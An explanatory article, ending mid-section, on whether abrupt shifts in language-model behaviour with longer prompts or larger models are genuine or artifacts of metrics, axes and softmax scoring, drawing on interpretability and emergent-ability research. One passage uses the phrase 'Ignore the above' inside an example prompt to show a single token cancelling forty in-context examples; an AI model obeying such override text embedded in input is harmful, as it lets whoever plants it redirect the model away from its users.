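# Whether sudden behavior changes in long prompts are real discontinuities or artifacts of measurement

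## How a growing prompt changes a model's answers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it, which is called the prompt or context. Researchers measure context length in tokens, worked examples or conversation turns. Training fixes the network's internal numbers, called weights, but the same model can still behave very differently on short and long prompts, and some of these differences seem to appear suddenly. For example, a chatbot can take on a persona, start following a rule that had no visible effect a few examples earlier, or start predicting moves around a network of words that appears only in the prompt.

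Researchers disagree about whether such a switch reflects a reorganization inside the model or a gradual change that looks sudden because of how it was measured. The same disagreement arose earlier over "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew larger.

### From tokens to an answer

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token selects a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at a given token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a plain sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

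h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_ℓ is the vector after ℓ layers. Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) parts of layer k. The MLP works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions, so the early examples in a prompt can affect an answer at the end only through attention.

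The attention part consists of attention heads that run in parallel. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers with 32 heads in each. A head computes a vector called a query at the current position, and a key and a value at this position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream.

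In these models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so adding text to the end of a prompt does not change anything already computed. It does give the newest position more material to draw on. But because a head's attention weights always sum to one, adding examples does not necessarily increase their total share of attention by much. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), one head placed 0.18 of its attention weight on the relevant examples when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine.

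After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Something then has to pick a token. One option is to draw at random according to the probabilities. Another is to take the argmax, the token with the highest probability, however slim its lead.

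Often only two answers matter, and then the useful quantity is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If each answer is a single token, the softmax denominators cancel and the log-odds is the difference between the two logits, z_A − z_B. Researchers usually give it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A log-odds of 2 nats means one answer is about seven times as probable as the other.

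The log-odds of one answer over another also splits into contributions from individual heads and MLPs, because the residual stream is a sum and, for any one prompt, the step from it to the logits preserves that sum. On prompts with twelve examples, Gao and Gao found that the log-odds in Qwen3-4B favored the right label by an average of 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats and attention in the nine layers before that contributed 0.14, while the late MLPs reduced the total by 0.11.

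### A reversed rule

In-context learning is a change in a model's predictions caused by material in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Suppose a prompt lists short film reviews with reversed labels, so that every glowing review is labeled "negative" and every damning one "positive", and ends with a new, unlabeled review. After two such examples, a model will probably still label the new review in the usual way, because its training contained a vast amount of text in which "negative" means negative. After many examples, it may follow the reversed rule.

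The figures below are invented. In this hypothetical model, the log-odds of the reversed label start at −5 and rise by 0.2 nats with each reversed example.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds of the reversed label | Its probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.6 | 1% | usual label |
| 10 | −3.0 | 5% | usual label |
| 20 | −1.0 | 27% | usual label |
| 24 | −0.2 | 45% | usual label |
| 26 | +0.2 | 55% | reversed label |
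| 30 | +1.0 | 73% | reversed label |
| 40 | +3.0 | 95% | reversed label |
| 50 | +5.0 | 99% | reversed label |

When the two labels are the only possible answers, the log-odds L give a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). The same 0.2-nat change in L barely affects p at 2 examples or at 50, and affects it most around 25.

Real models change less neatly than such a table suggests, and some never reach its last row. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that only larger models could override the ordinary meaning of labels. When every label in the prompt was reversed, the GPT-3 models it tested fell to chance accuracy but did not go on to follow the reversed rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the reversed labels on about 52% of film reviews, barely above chance. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context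 Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that Llama and Falcon models predicted reversed labels clearly better than chance, but with less certainty than ordinary labels, even when the prompt was as full as the models allowed. Models that do reverse may need many examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that models needed substantially more examples to adopt a reversed labeling of financial news than to answer in line with a given persona.

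Gao and Gao give a sense of what goes on beneath a hesitant answer. They ran the same twelve-example prompts with ordinary and with exchanged labels, then added and subtracted the two results. In Qwen3-4B the part of the log-odds that followed the examples came to about 2.9 nats and the part that followed the meaning of the words to about 2.5. With ordinary labels the two add up to a lead of 5.4 nats. With exchanged labels they oppose each other and leave 0.35. So the examples can already have a large effect on the model while the top answer hangs on a small remainder, and a modest further change in either part could tip it. (Gao and Gao varied the size of the model here and kept the number of examples at twelve, so their numbers do not trace the climb itself.)

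### Copying from earlier in the prompt

The best-known way for an example at the top of a prompt to affect a prediction at the bottom is through an induction circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes this circuit as two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about the previous token into each position. The second uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit makes "sat" more likely. This doesn't depend on prior knowledge of cats or mats, so the circuit also works on random tokens.

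Labeling a new review requires looser matching than finding an exact repeat, because the review has not appeared before. Gao and Gao traced heads that match the class of a sentence, such as a complaint, and copy the label that followed earlier sentences of that class. They regard these as induction heads that match a category instead of a repeated token.

The importance of induction heads to in-context learning depends partly on how that learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared that measure with accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples, across twelve models. Disabling induction heads mainly hurt the token-prediction measure. Task accuracy depended much more on function-vector heads, which output a compact encoding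 of the task. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of metric explains most of the earlier disagreement over which heads matter.

The relative importance of function-vector heads and induction heads may also shift along the prompt. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that the damage from disabling function-vector heads largely leveled off after the early tokens, while the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing with position. In the two models whose training added or reused layers, disabling induction heads eventually did more damage than disabling function-vector heads. A model can therefore come to rely on different components as its context grows, without switching at a particular point.

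### What an experimenter can record

At each context length there are several things to write down, and they do not all change in the same way.

| Quantity | What it is | Continuous or cut |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | One raw score per token in the vocabulary | Continuous |
| Probabilities | The logits after the softmax | Continuous, but compressed near 0 and 1 |
| Log-odds | Log of one answer's probability over the other's | Continuous |
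| Top answer (argmax) | The single most probable token | Cut where the lead changes hands |
| Accuracy | Share of test prompts with the right top answer | An average of cut results |
| Probe score | Output of a small classifier that reads a property from activations | Continuous, until someone turns it into yes or no |
| Distance between activations | How far apart two internal vectors lie | Continuous |

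A readout is any step that turns an internal quantity into an answer or a score. Some readouts, such as the softmax, are part of the model. Whoever runs the model or the experiment adds others, such as argmax and the yes-or-no threshold on a probe.

Accuracy is the most common measure and the one that discards the most information. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models descriptions of dogs and counted an answer as right whenever "dog" was more probable than "cat", by any margin. Each prompt held eight labeled examples. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight were labeled "cat" and zero when all eight were. That drop could reflect a collapse in the probability of "dog", or only a small shift from slightly more probable than "cat" to slightly less. Liu also looked at the probability of "dog" directly and reports that it fell too.

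Kossen and colleagues also found the opposite in some cases, where accuracy stopped changing while the probabilities kept improving with every added example. Their method produces fine-grained curves with little compute, because a transformer makes a prediction at every position in a text. A single run over a prompt with 50 labeled examples therefore contains the prediction for the second label after one example, for the third after two, and so on.

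Probes and distances are computed from the activations, the vectors inside the model. They need a different kind of care, even though they look like more direct evidence of what happens there. A probe can show that a property is recoverable from the activations even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues stress that showing the model uses the property requires intervening on the activations and checking whether the output changes.

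Suppose a model's accuracy on the reversed rule is near 0% with 20 examples and near 100% with 30. The invented model above, whose log-odds rise at a steady rate, would produce this jump if every test review had the same log-odds. A model with a component that starts to act only once the prompt contains the right material could also produce it.

Gao and Gao found components roughly like that. With made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", they saw the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. In Qwen3-4B, they traced part of this improvement to a set of early attention heads that detect whether any label has occurred twice. The resulting signal shifts later heads' attention from the prompt's first token, where it otherwise stays, toward the labeled examples. When they disabled the early heads and put the signal back in by hand, one later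 head's attention to the first token dropped from 0.91 to 0.37. The early heads account for only about half of the signal, and the source of the rest is unknown.

If accuracy jumps between 20 and 30 examples, then, what changed inside the model?

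## What "discontinuous" can mean when context comes in whole tokens

A function is discontinuous at a point if its values do not approach its value there as the input approaches that point. Context length cannot get arbitrarily close to a value without reaching it, because a prompt can have 24 examples or 25 but no number in between. The model's outputs at both lengths are also finite, so a smooth curve can always pass through the measurements, however steep it has to be. No model's behavior is therefore discontinuous in context length in this strict sense. Researchers who write "abrupt", "discontinuous" or "phase transition" must mean something else, and they use these terms in at least six ways.

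### A large change from one added token

The simplest substitute is to compare a prompt with the same prompt plus one token, and call the change in behavior abrupt if it exceeds a size fixed in advance. Suppose a prompt lists forty film reviews with reversed labels, then the words "Ignore the above", then a new review. Before the word "above", the sentence could still become "Ignore the typos". Because that one word cancels all forty examples, a model that follows instructions should make a large jump back to the usual labels rather than a gradual change.

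In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) give a similar case, though they varied a number in the prompt rather than the prompt's length. They asked models whether T is larger than 42, for many whole numbers T, and measured how much the distribution of answers differed on either side of each value. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the difference peaked sharply around 42, where the correct answer changes, and was nearly flat elsewhere. When the prompt was just the number, all the Pythia models they tested showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 up as two.

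A single token can change a model's output only so much in a very long prompt. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved this for prompts of equal length that end in the same token. For any change ε in the output probabilities, there is a fraction δ, which depends only on the model, such that replacing no more than that fraction of the tokens cannot move the output by more than ε. (The proof assumes that the vectors encoding position stay bounded, which holds for most common designs.) If δ were 1%, replacing one token might change the output by more than ε in a prompt of 50 tokens but not in one of 1,000. The theorem doesn't give the size of δ in real models. The output can also fail to jump when it should. In a test with 100 Python functions, Pasten and colleagues changed a single token to introduce a syntax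 error, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded to the change in only 21% of cases.

When a model writes out the solution to a math problem, each token it produces joins the context for the next one. Researchers can estimate the chance of an eventual right answer by having the model continue many times from the same point, but noise in these estimates can look like a jump. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 64 continuations at every token. In one solution, the estimated chance fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at a single token. To allow for noise, they counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.24 in this case. They then drew fresh continuations from failed solutions, starting just before or just after the first token that caused such a drop. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time when it started before that token and 23% of the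 time when it started after it.

Some of the drops that exceed that margin are probably still noise. For Qwen3-8B, Ko and colleagues class 48% of the drops as "deterministic", meaning the model gave the token a probability above 0.99. But if the model was almost certain to write that token, almost every continuation from just before it also contains it, so the true chance of success can't change by more than about one percentage point when the token is added. These drops are most likely noise, because a solution can contain hundreds of tokens, and with a separate test at each one, some will exceed the margin by luck.

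### Steep curves and kinks

A curve can also be steep without any single step that stands out. In the invented model of the previous section, the log-odds of the reversed label rise by 0.2 nats per example. Going from a probability of 10% to 90% takes 2 × ln 9, or about 4.4 nats, which is 22 examples at that rate. At 2 nats per example it would take about two examples, and at 10 nats less than one. At 10 nats the measurements would look like a step, although the underlying formula is just as smooth. Reporting the width of the change in tokens or examples is therefore more informative than calling it "sudden".

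At a kink the curve stays connected but its slope changes. Suppose a prompt opens with 300 tokens of legal boilerplate, followed by the reversed reviews. The log-odds stay flat through the boilerplate and then start to climb by 0.2 nats per example. No example causes a large change, but nobody could have predicted the climb from the flat part. (The cause of this kink is the prompt. Whether a kink in graph-tracing experiments has a deeper cause, akin to the sudden joining-up of a random network, is a question for a later section.)

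Statisticians look for steps and kinks with change-point models, which cut a series into segments and fit a separate straight line to each. A change in the line's intercept is a step, and a change in its slope is a kink. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used such a model on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote out step by step. On one trivia question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34 of the response, where there was a clear step as the distribution collapsed onto a different actress. The method is less decisive on less dramatic curves because it compares the segmented fit with a single straight line. A smooth S-shaped curve doesn't fit a single straight line either, so the model can also find a change point there.

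### Transitions that sharpen with size

Physicists use "phase transition" in a stricter sense. The equations of statistical physics give a smooth curve for any finite number of molecules, even at the temperature where water seems to boil all at once. The curve gets steeper as the number grows, and becomes a true jump only in the limit of infinitely many molecules. Researchers test for this with finite-size scaling, in which they measure the same transition in systems of several sizes and check whether it narrows at the predicted rate.

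A vote shows how it works. Suppose n people each prefer a new rule with probability q, independently of one another, and the majority decides. For every n, the chance that the new rule wins is a smooth function of q. But the range of q over which this chance climbs from 10% to 90% is about 1.28/√n wide. That is 0.128 with 100 voters and 0.0128 with 10,000. If the horizontal axis shows (q − 0.5)√n instead of q, the curves for all large n lie on top of one another. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) gives the general form, as a hypothesis about language models and not as a result:

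m(γ; N) ≈ N^(−β/ν) · F((γ − γ_c) · N^(1/ν))

Here m is the measured quantity, γ is what the experimenter varies, γ_c is its critical value and N is the size of the system. The exponents β and ν are constants, and F is the same function for every N. In the vote, γ is q, β is 0 and ν is 2.

In a prompt experiment, γ would be the context length. N would have to be something else that can grow, such as the number of weights in the model or the number of words in a network that the prompt describes. A single curve from a single model can't provide this kind of evidence, however steep it is. Such evidence exists outside prompt experiments. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) reports that the transition in which neural networks lose accuracy as noise increases gets narrower as the networks gain units, but remains continuous at any finite size. *Scaling limit of the Random Language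 Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a mathematical model of random grammars, which changes smoothly in finite simulations and sharply only in the limit.

Others use the term more loosely. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026), an AI agent had to keep track of rooms, containers and objects in a puzzle. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every puzzle with 5 things to track and none with 20 or more. Song and Cai call this a "finite-grid phase transition", meaning a large fall in success between neighboring settings, and explicitly say they are not claiming a limit or a scaling law. Their definition depends on the spacing of the settings, which were 5, 10, 20 and 40 in the main experiment, because even a gradual decline could qualify if the settings were far enough apart.

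### Two clusters of outcomes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points for each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with almost none in between. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. But anyone who trained only one model per size could see a jump, because one model happened to come from the failing group and the next from the successful one. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created them.

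The horizontal axis in that study is model size. An equivalent test for context would fix the number of examples, vary which examples appear and in what order, and plot a histogram of the results. The histogram should show log-odds, because converting them to probabilities can split one cluster into two. For example, if the log-odds across prompts form a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 nats, about 33% of the prompts give a probability below 0.1, another 33% give one above 0.9, and the remaining 34% fall in between.

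### A change of mechanism

A model can also change how it produces an answer, with or without a jump in behavior. Asked for the capital of France, a model will answer "Paris" from what it learned in training. If the prompt already contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model may copy the word instead. The answer is the same and its probability may barely change, but different components could be producing it. Detecting the difference would require intervening on those components.

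Gradual internal change can also produce a sudden change in behavior. Barez and colleagues describe grokking, in which a small network trained on modular arithmetic first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. The circuit that solves new problems grows gradually during the long period in which test accuracy stays flat. They also cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly became induction heads and their contributions added up to a sharp overall change. Both cases concern training, during which the weights change. They show that the timing and sharpness of a behavioral change don't reliably indicate those of the internal change.

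Song and Cai's agents are an example more closely related to context length, since their context grew with every step. The agents kept a written record of the puzzle's state. In failed runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the record's average accuracy was 84% three steps before the first invalid action, then 68%, then 51%, and 39% at the action itself. The record was already deteriorating before the first invalid action, which is a yes-or-no event.

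### The model's softmax and the experimenter's scoring

Two steps can bend a straight line into a steep curve. One is the softmax, which is part of the model, so when it turns a steady rise in log-odds into a rapid rise in probability, users really do get different answers. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strong the effect is. In the formula that Arnold and colleagues give, the model divides every logit by T before applying the softmax. With two possible answers, this also divides the log-odds by T. In the invented model, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 22 examples at a temperature of 1 and about two at 0.1. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the top token and the climb becomes a step. The product's behavior really does change more sharply, but the logits are identical in all three cases, so the sharper change gives us no new information about the layers that computed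 them.

The other step is the scoring that an experimenter adds afterwards. Suppose a researcher records that a model "has adopted the persona" whenever the probability of an in-character answer exceeds 50%. A rise from 49% to 51% changes the record from no to yes, but a user would need thousands of conversations to notice any difference. Only this kind of scoring can produce a pure artifact, a jump in the graph without a jump in the model's behavior. Argmax can be part of the chatbot or part of the scoring. Users experience the flip if the chatbot always picks the top token, but not if it samples its tokens and only the researcher takes the argmax.

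### What the horizontal axis does

The choice of axis can make a change look sudden even when the score is a plain probability. Suppose the probability of some answer is N/1000, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt.

| Tokens (N) | Probability | Rise since the previous row | Rise per added token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
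| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.001 |

On a linear axis this is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, where the four rows are equally far apart, the curve stays near zero for two thirds of the graph and then rises steeply. A probability of log₁₀(N)/3 is instead a straight line on the logarithmic axis, but on a linear one it rises steeply at the start, reaching 0.67 after only 100 of the 1,000 tokens. A large change from one added token shows up on any axis, and so does a kink, but how steep a smooth curve looks depends on the axis.

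Earlier reports of sudden abilities had relied on logarithmic axes, so Hong and Hong looked for a transition on a linear one in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Their axis was training time, not context length. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random starting points, and sampled 30,000 characters of output at each checkpoint. They counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Between epochs 230 and 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text), several statistics changed together. The average length of correct words started to climb from about 1.5 characters toward 2.5, the variety of incorrect words peaked, and two measures of how evenly words were spread through the text showed sharp bends. The training loss, which measures prediction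 error, stayed smooth.

Hong and Hong argue that agreement among several continuous statistics rules out a measurement artifact. Agreement does make a fluke in any one statistic less likely, and the linear axis removes the logarithmic effect. But the statistics are not independent, because they all come from the same generated text. By default, the model generated that text by always choosing the most probable character, and the words were then given all-or-nothing labels. A small shift in the underlying probabilities could change many of the chosen characters at once, which would affect every statistic.

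One of the reported changes doesn't require a sudden cause. Hong and Hong counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is 1 for rare, random events and lower for evenly spread ones. During training it fell from near 1 for correct words and rose toward 1 for incorrect ones, which they call a flip. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words per window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. A slow rise in p would then produce the whole flip. It would not produce the sharp bends around epoch 240, which remain evidence that the output changed quickly then. Those bends could still belong to a steep but smooth curve. Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling and any link to the network's internals to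 future work.

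## How a metric can turn gradual change into a jump

By 2022, researchers had reported more than a hundred emergent abilities, meaning abilities of larger models that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller ones. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

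Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in ability as models grow can come from how researchers score answers. A model's performance on single tokens improves smoothly with size, but the score can still jump because it is a nonlinear or discontinuous function of that performance. Small test sets also make weak performance look like none at all, and testing only a few model sizes leaves the middle of the climb unmeasured.

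### From token probabilities to scores

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, often close to a power law, and Schaeffer and colleagues use this form as an illustration:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α < 0

Here N is the number of weights, and c and α are constants. The probability of the right token is p = e^(−loss(N)), which rises smoothly toward 1.

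An exact-match score gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If each of k tokens is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^k. A multiple-choice score gives a point if the right option is the most probable.

Scores that change more gradually can use the same outputs. Token edit distance is the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, or about k(1 − p). The Brier score is the squared error of the probabilities, or (1 − p)² in the simplest two-option case. The table gives all four scores for five-token answers and two-option questions.

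| Probability p of the right token or option | Exact match | Wrong tokens out of five | Multiple choice | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An increase from 0.2 to 0.4 adds one percentage point to exact match, while an increase from 0.8 to 1.0 adds 67. The curve is steep at the end but continuous. Only the multiple-choice score actually jumps, at the point where the right option overtakes the wrong one.

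With more than two options, the probability at which the score changes from 0 to 1 depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. If the right option has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, the model scores 1. If a single wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model scores 0. The score would also go from 0 to 1 if the right option rose from 0.37 to 0.39 while the most likely wrong option fell from 0.39 to 0.37.

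Small test sets hide the low end of the exact-match curve. On 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.0003 will almost certainly get none right, and a model with a true score of 0.01 will get none right about 36% of the time. A test would need about 9,400 questions to have a 95% chance of showing even one success from the weaker model. Schaeffer and colleagues also had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next, so any change between those two sizes looks like a single step.

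The three-digit addition results allow a rough check. If accuracy is p^k, then −ln(accuracy) equals k times the loss, so it should also follow a power law. Its values for the three models are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. A power law through the smallest and largest models predicts an accuracy of about 10% for the middle one, close to the 8% measured. A smooth curve can therefore account for one of the best-known jumps. But three points are a weak test of a formula with two free constants, and this fit requires the loss on addition to fall about twentyfold while the model grows 29-fold, which is far faster than a model's overall loss falls.

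### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. With exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as p^k predicts.

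Berti and colleagues object that the graph with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than one from 0.1% to 1%. They are right that accuracy on the longer answers still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest, but the formula predicts a large rise at that point. The extra questions removed the flat stretch at zero before the rise, and with it the impression that the smaller models couldn't do the task at all.

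For models they could not run, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so if the jumps came from the models alone, they should also appear under other metrics. But at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a separate, hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple choice accounted for more than 92% of cases.

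The count of five depends on a strict rule. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues report that the result counted as emergent only if it exceeded 100. On a scale from 0 to 100, this requires a typical change of less than one point. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. A looser rule might well have found emergence under more metrics, but the hand-annotated list, which did not use this rule, supports the same conclusion.

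Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks under the multiple-choice score, but not under the Brier score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a Brier score can improve even when the model has learned nothing about the questions. For example, on questions with four options that are each right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, summing the squared errors over all four options. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Lower is better, but the second model's predictions contain no more information about which answer is right.

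By Du and colleagues' reckoning, only the largest LaMDA model beat this kind of uninformed guessing on the four tasks that the 2023 paper displays. If so, the smooth improvement among the smaller models was mostly a loss of misplaced confidence. (The reckoning rests on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalized the scores.)

In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. As small networks that compress and rebuild photographs grew, their error fell steadily. But when the researchers instead counted the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain network size. Networks that read handwritten digits showed a similar effect when they got credit only for classifying every digit in a group correctly. With groups of ten, raising accuracy on single digits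 from 90% to 99% raises the share of groups classified correctly from about 35% to about 90%. These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not whether it created any particular jump in a language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say that some could be real.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Du and colleagues also found changes that did not depend on the choice of metric. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They plotted performance against pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. For the exam questions, they found the same turning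 point in the probability of the right option, and in the Brier score if 0.75 counts as chance.

This is good evidence against a pure scoring artifact. At a probability of 25%, the softmax responds strongly to changes in the logits, so a steady rise in the log-odds of the right option should show up immediately, unless the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter regardless of the question. But performance rises gradually after the turning point, which makes it a kink rather than a jump. The result therefore shows only that some abilities start late.

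Zhao and colleagues, whose addition models split into a successful and a failing group, found a similar split in existing language models. They made 80 copies of a small Qwen model, each with different random values in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one group stayed near zero while another scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. With more than 20% exam questions, all the copies scored about 25% or higher. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. But much of the difference between them was whether a copy had learned to answer with a letter, a simpler skill than the exam is meant to test.

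Some such jumps coincide with a known change inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights acquire certain capabilities abruptly during training, and that the timing varies with the random starting point. The jumps occur when a model learns attention patterns that the task requires.

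Some scores that give partial credit can still turn a small change into a large one. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which scores matching runs of up to four words, as evidence for real emergence. But in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. A perfect three-word translation can also get a BLEU score of zero, because it contains no run of four words.

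A continuous score doesn't guarantee a predictable curve either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced multiple-choice accuracy back to the underlying probabilities for five families of models. On a test of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly (above 0.75) with training computation for about 90% of the questions. After the right answer's probability was divided by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of the questions showed such a strong correlation. The division involves no threshold, but its result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which can vary by orders of magnitude even when the right answer's probability is the same. Scoring by accuracy weakened the correlations further, and switching to the Brier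 score, which is continuous, did not restore them.

Measuring more models can also make a jump disappear. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling models of many designs would smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes, so this result does not rule out jumps within a single model family.

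Barez and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. They cite sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. They also describe a theory that models learn many separate skills abruptly, while the average loss declines smoothly because some skills are needed more often than others. The 2023 argument relies on smooth average loss as evidence of smooth progress on addition, which it would not be if this theory is correct.

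Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that debates over metrics miss what emergence is. On this view, an ability is emergent if it belongs to the whole network and nobody can derive it from the individual neurons, so the shape of a curve can't settle the question. That may be a better definition of emergence, but it leaves open whether a given jump on a graph reflects a sudden change in the model.

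### When only the right answer counts

If someone uses a model to add up invoices, a total with one wrong digit is useless. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei does not find the objection about metrics convincing, and Quanta Magazine reports his view that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. On this view, exact match measures the ability accurately, and partial credit misrepresents progress.

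The gentler scores also hide some differences between errors. In an account of the 2023 work, Stanford HAI criticizes exact match for treating an answer with one wrong digit like one with a billion wrong digits. Token edit distance fixes that, but it doesn't account for which digit is wrong. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, the answers 2724 and 9725 are both one edit away from the correct one, though the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1.

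Even the probability of the right option can be misleading. Du and colleagues note that right and wrong options can become more probable together during training, in which case the model is not getting better at telling them apart. The log-odds of the right option over the wrong one avoid this problem because they rise only when the right option becomes more probable relative to the wrong one.

The best score therefore depends on what someone wants to know. A company deciding whether to trust a model with its invoices should use exact match, and the steep rise in that score is a real rise in usefulness. A researcher who wants to know whether something reorganized inside the model needs a score closer to the model's probabilities. Anyone trying to forecast an ability needs both, because a smooth score is of little use unless it also predicts when exact match will rise sharply.

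### The same argument for context length

In an experiment on long prompts the weights stay fixed and only the context grows, so each part of the argument needs checking again.

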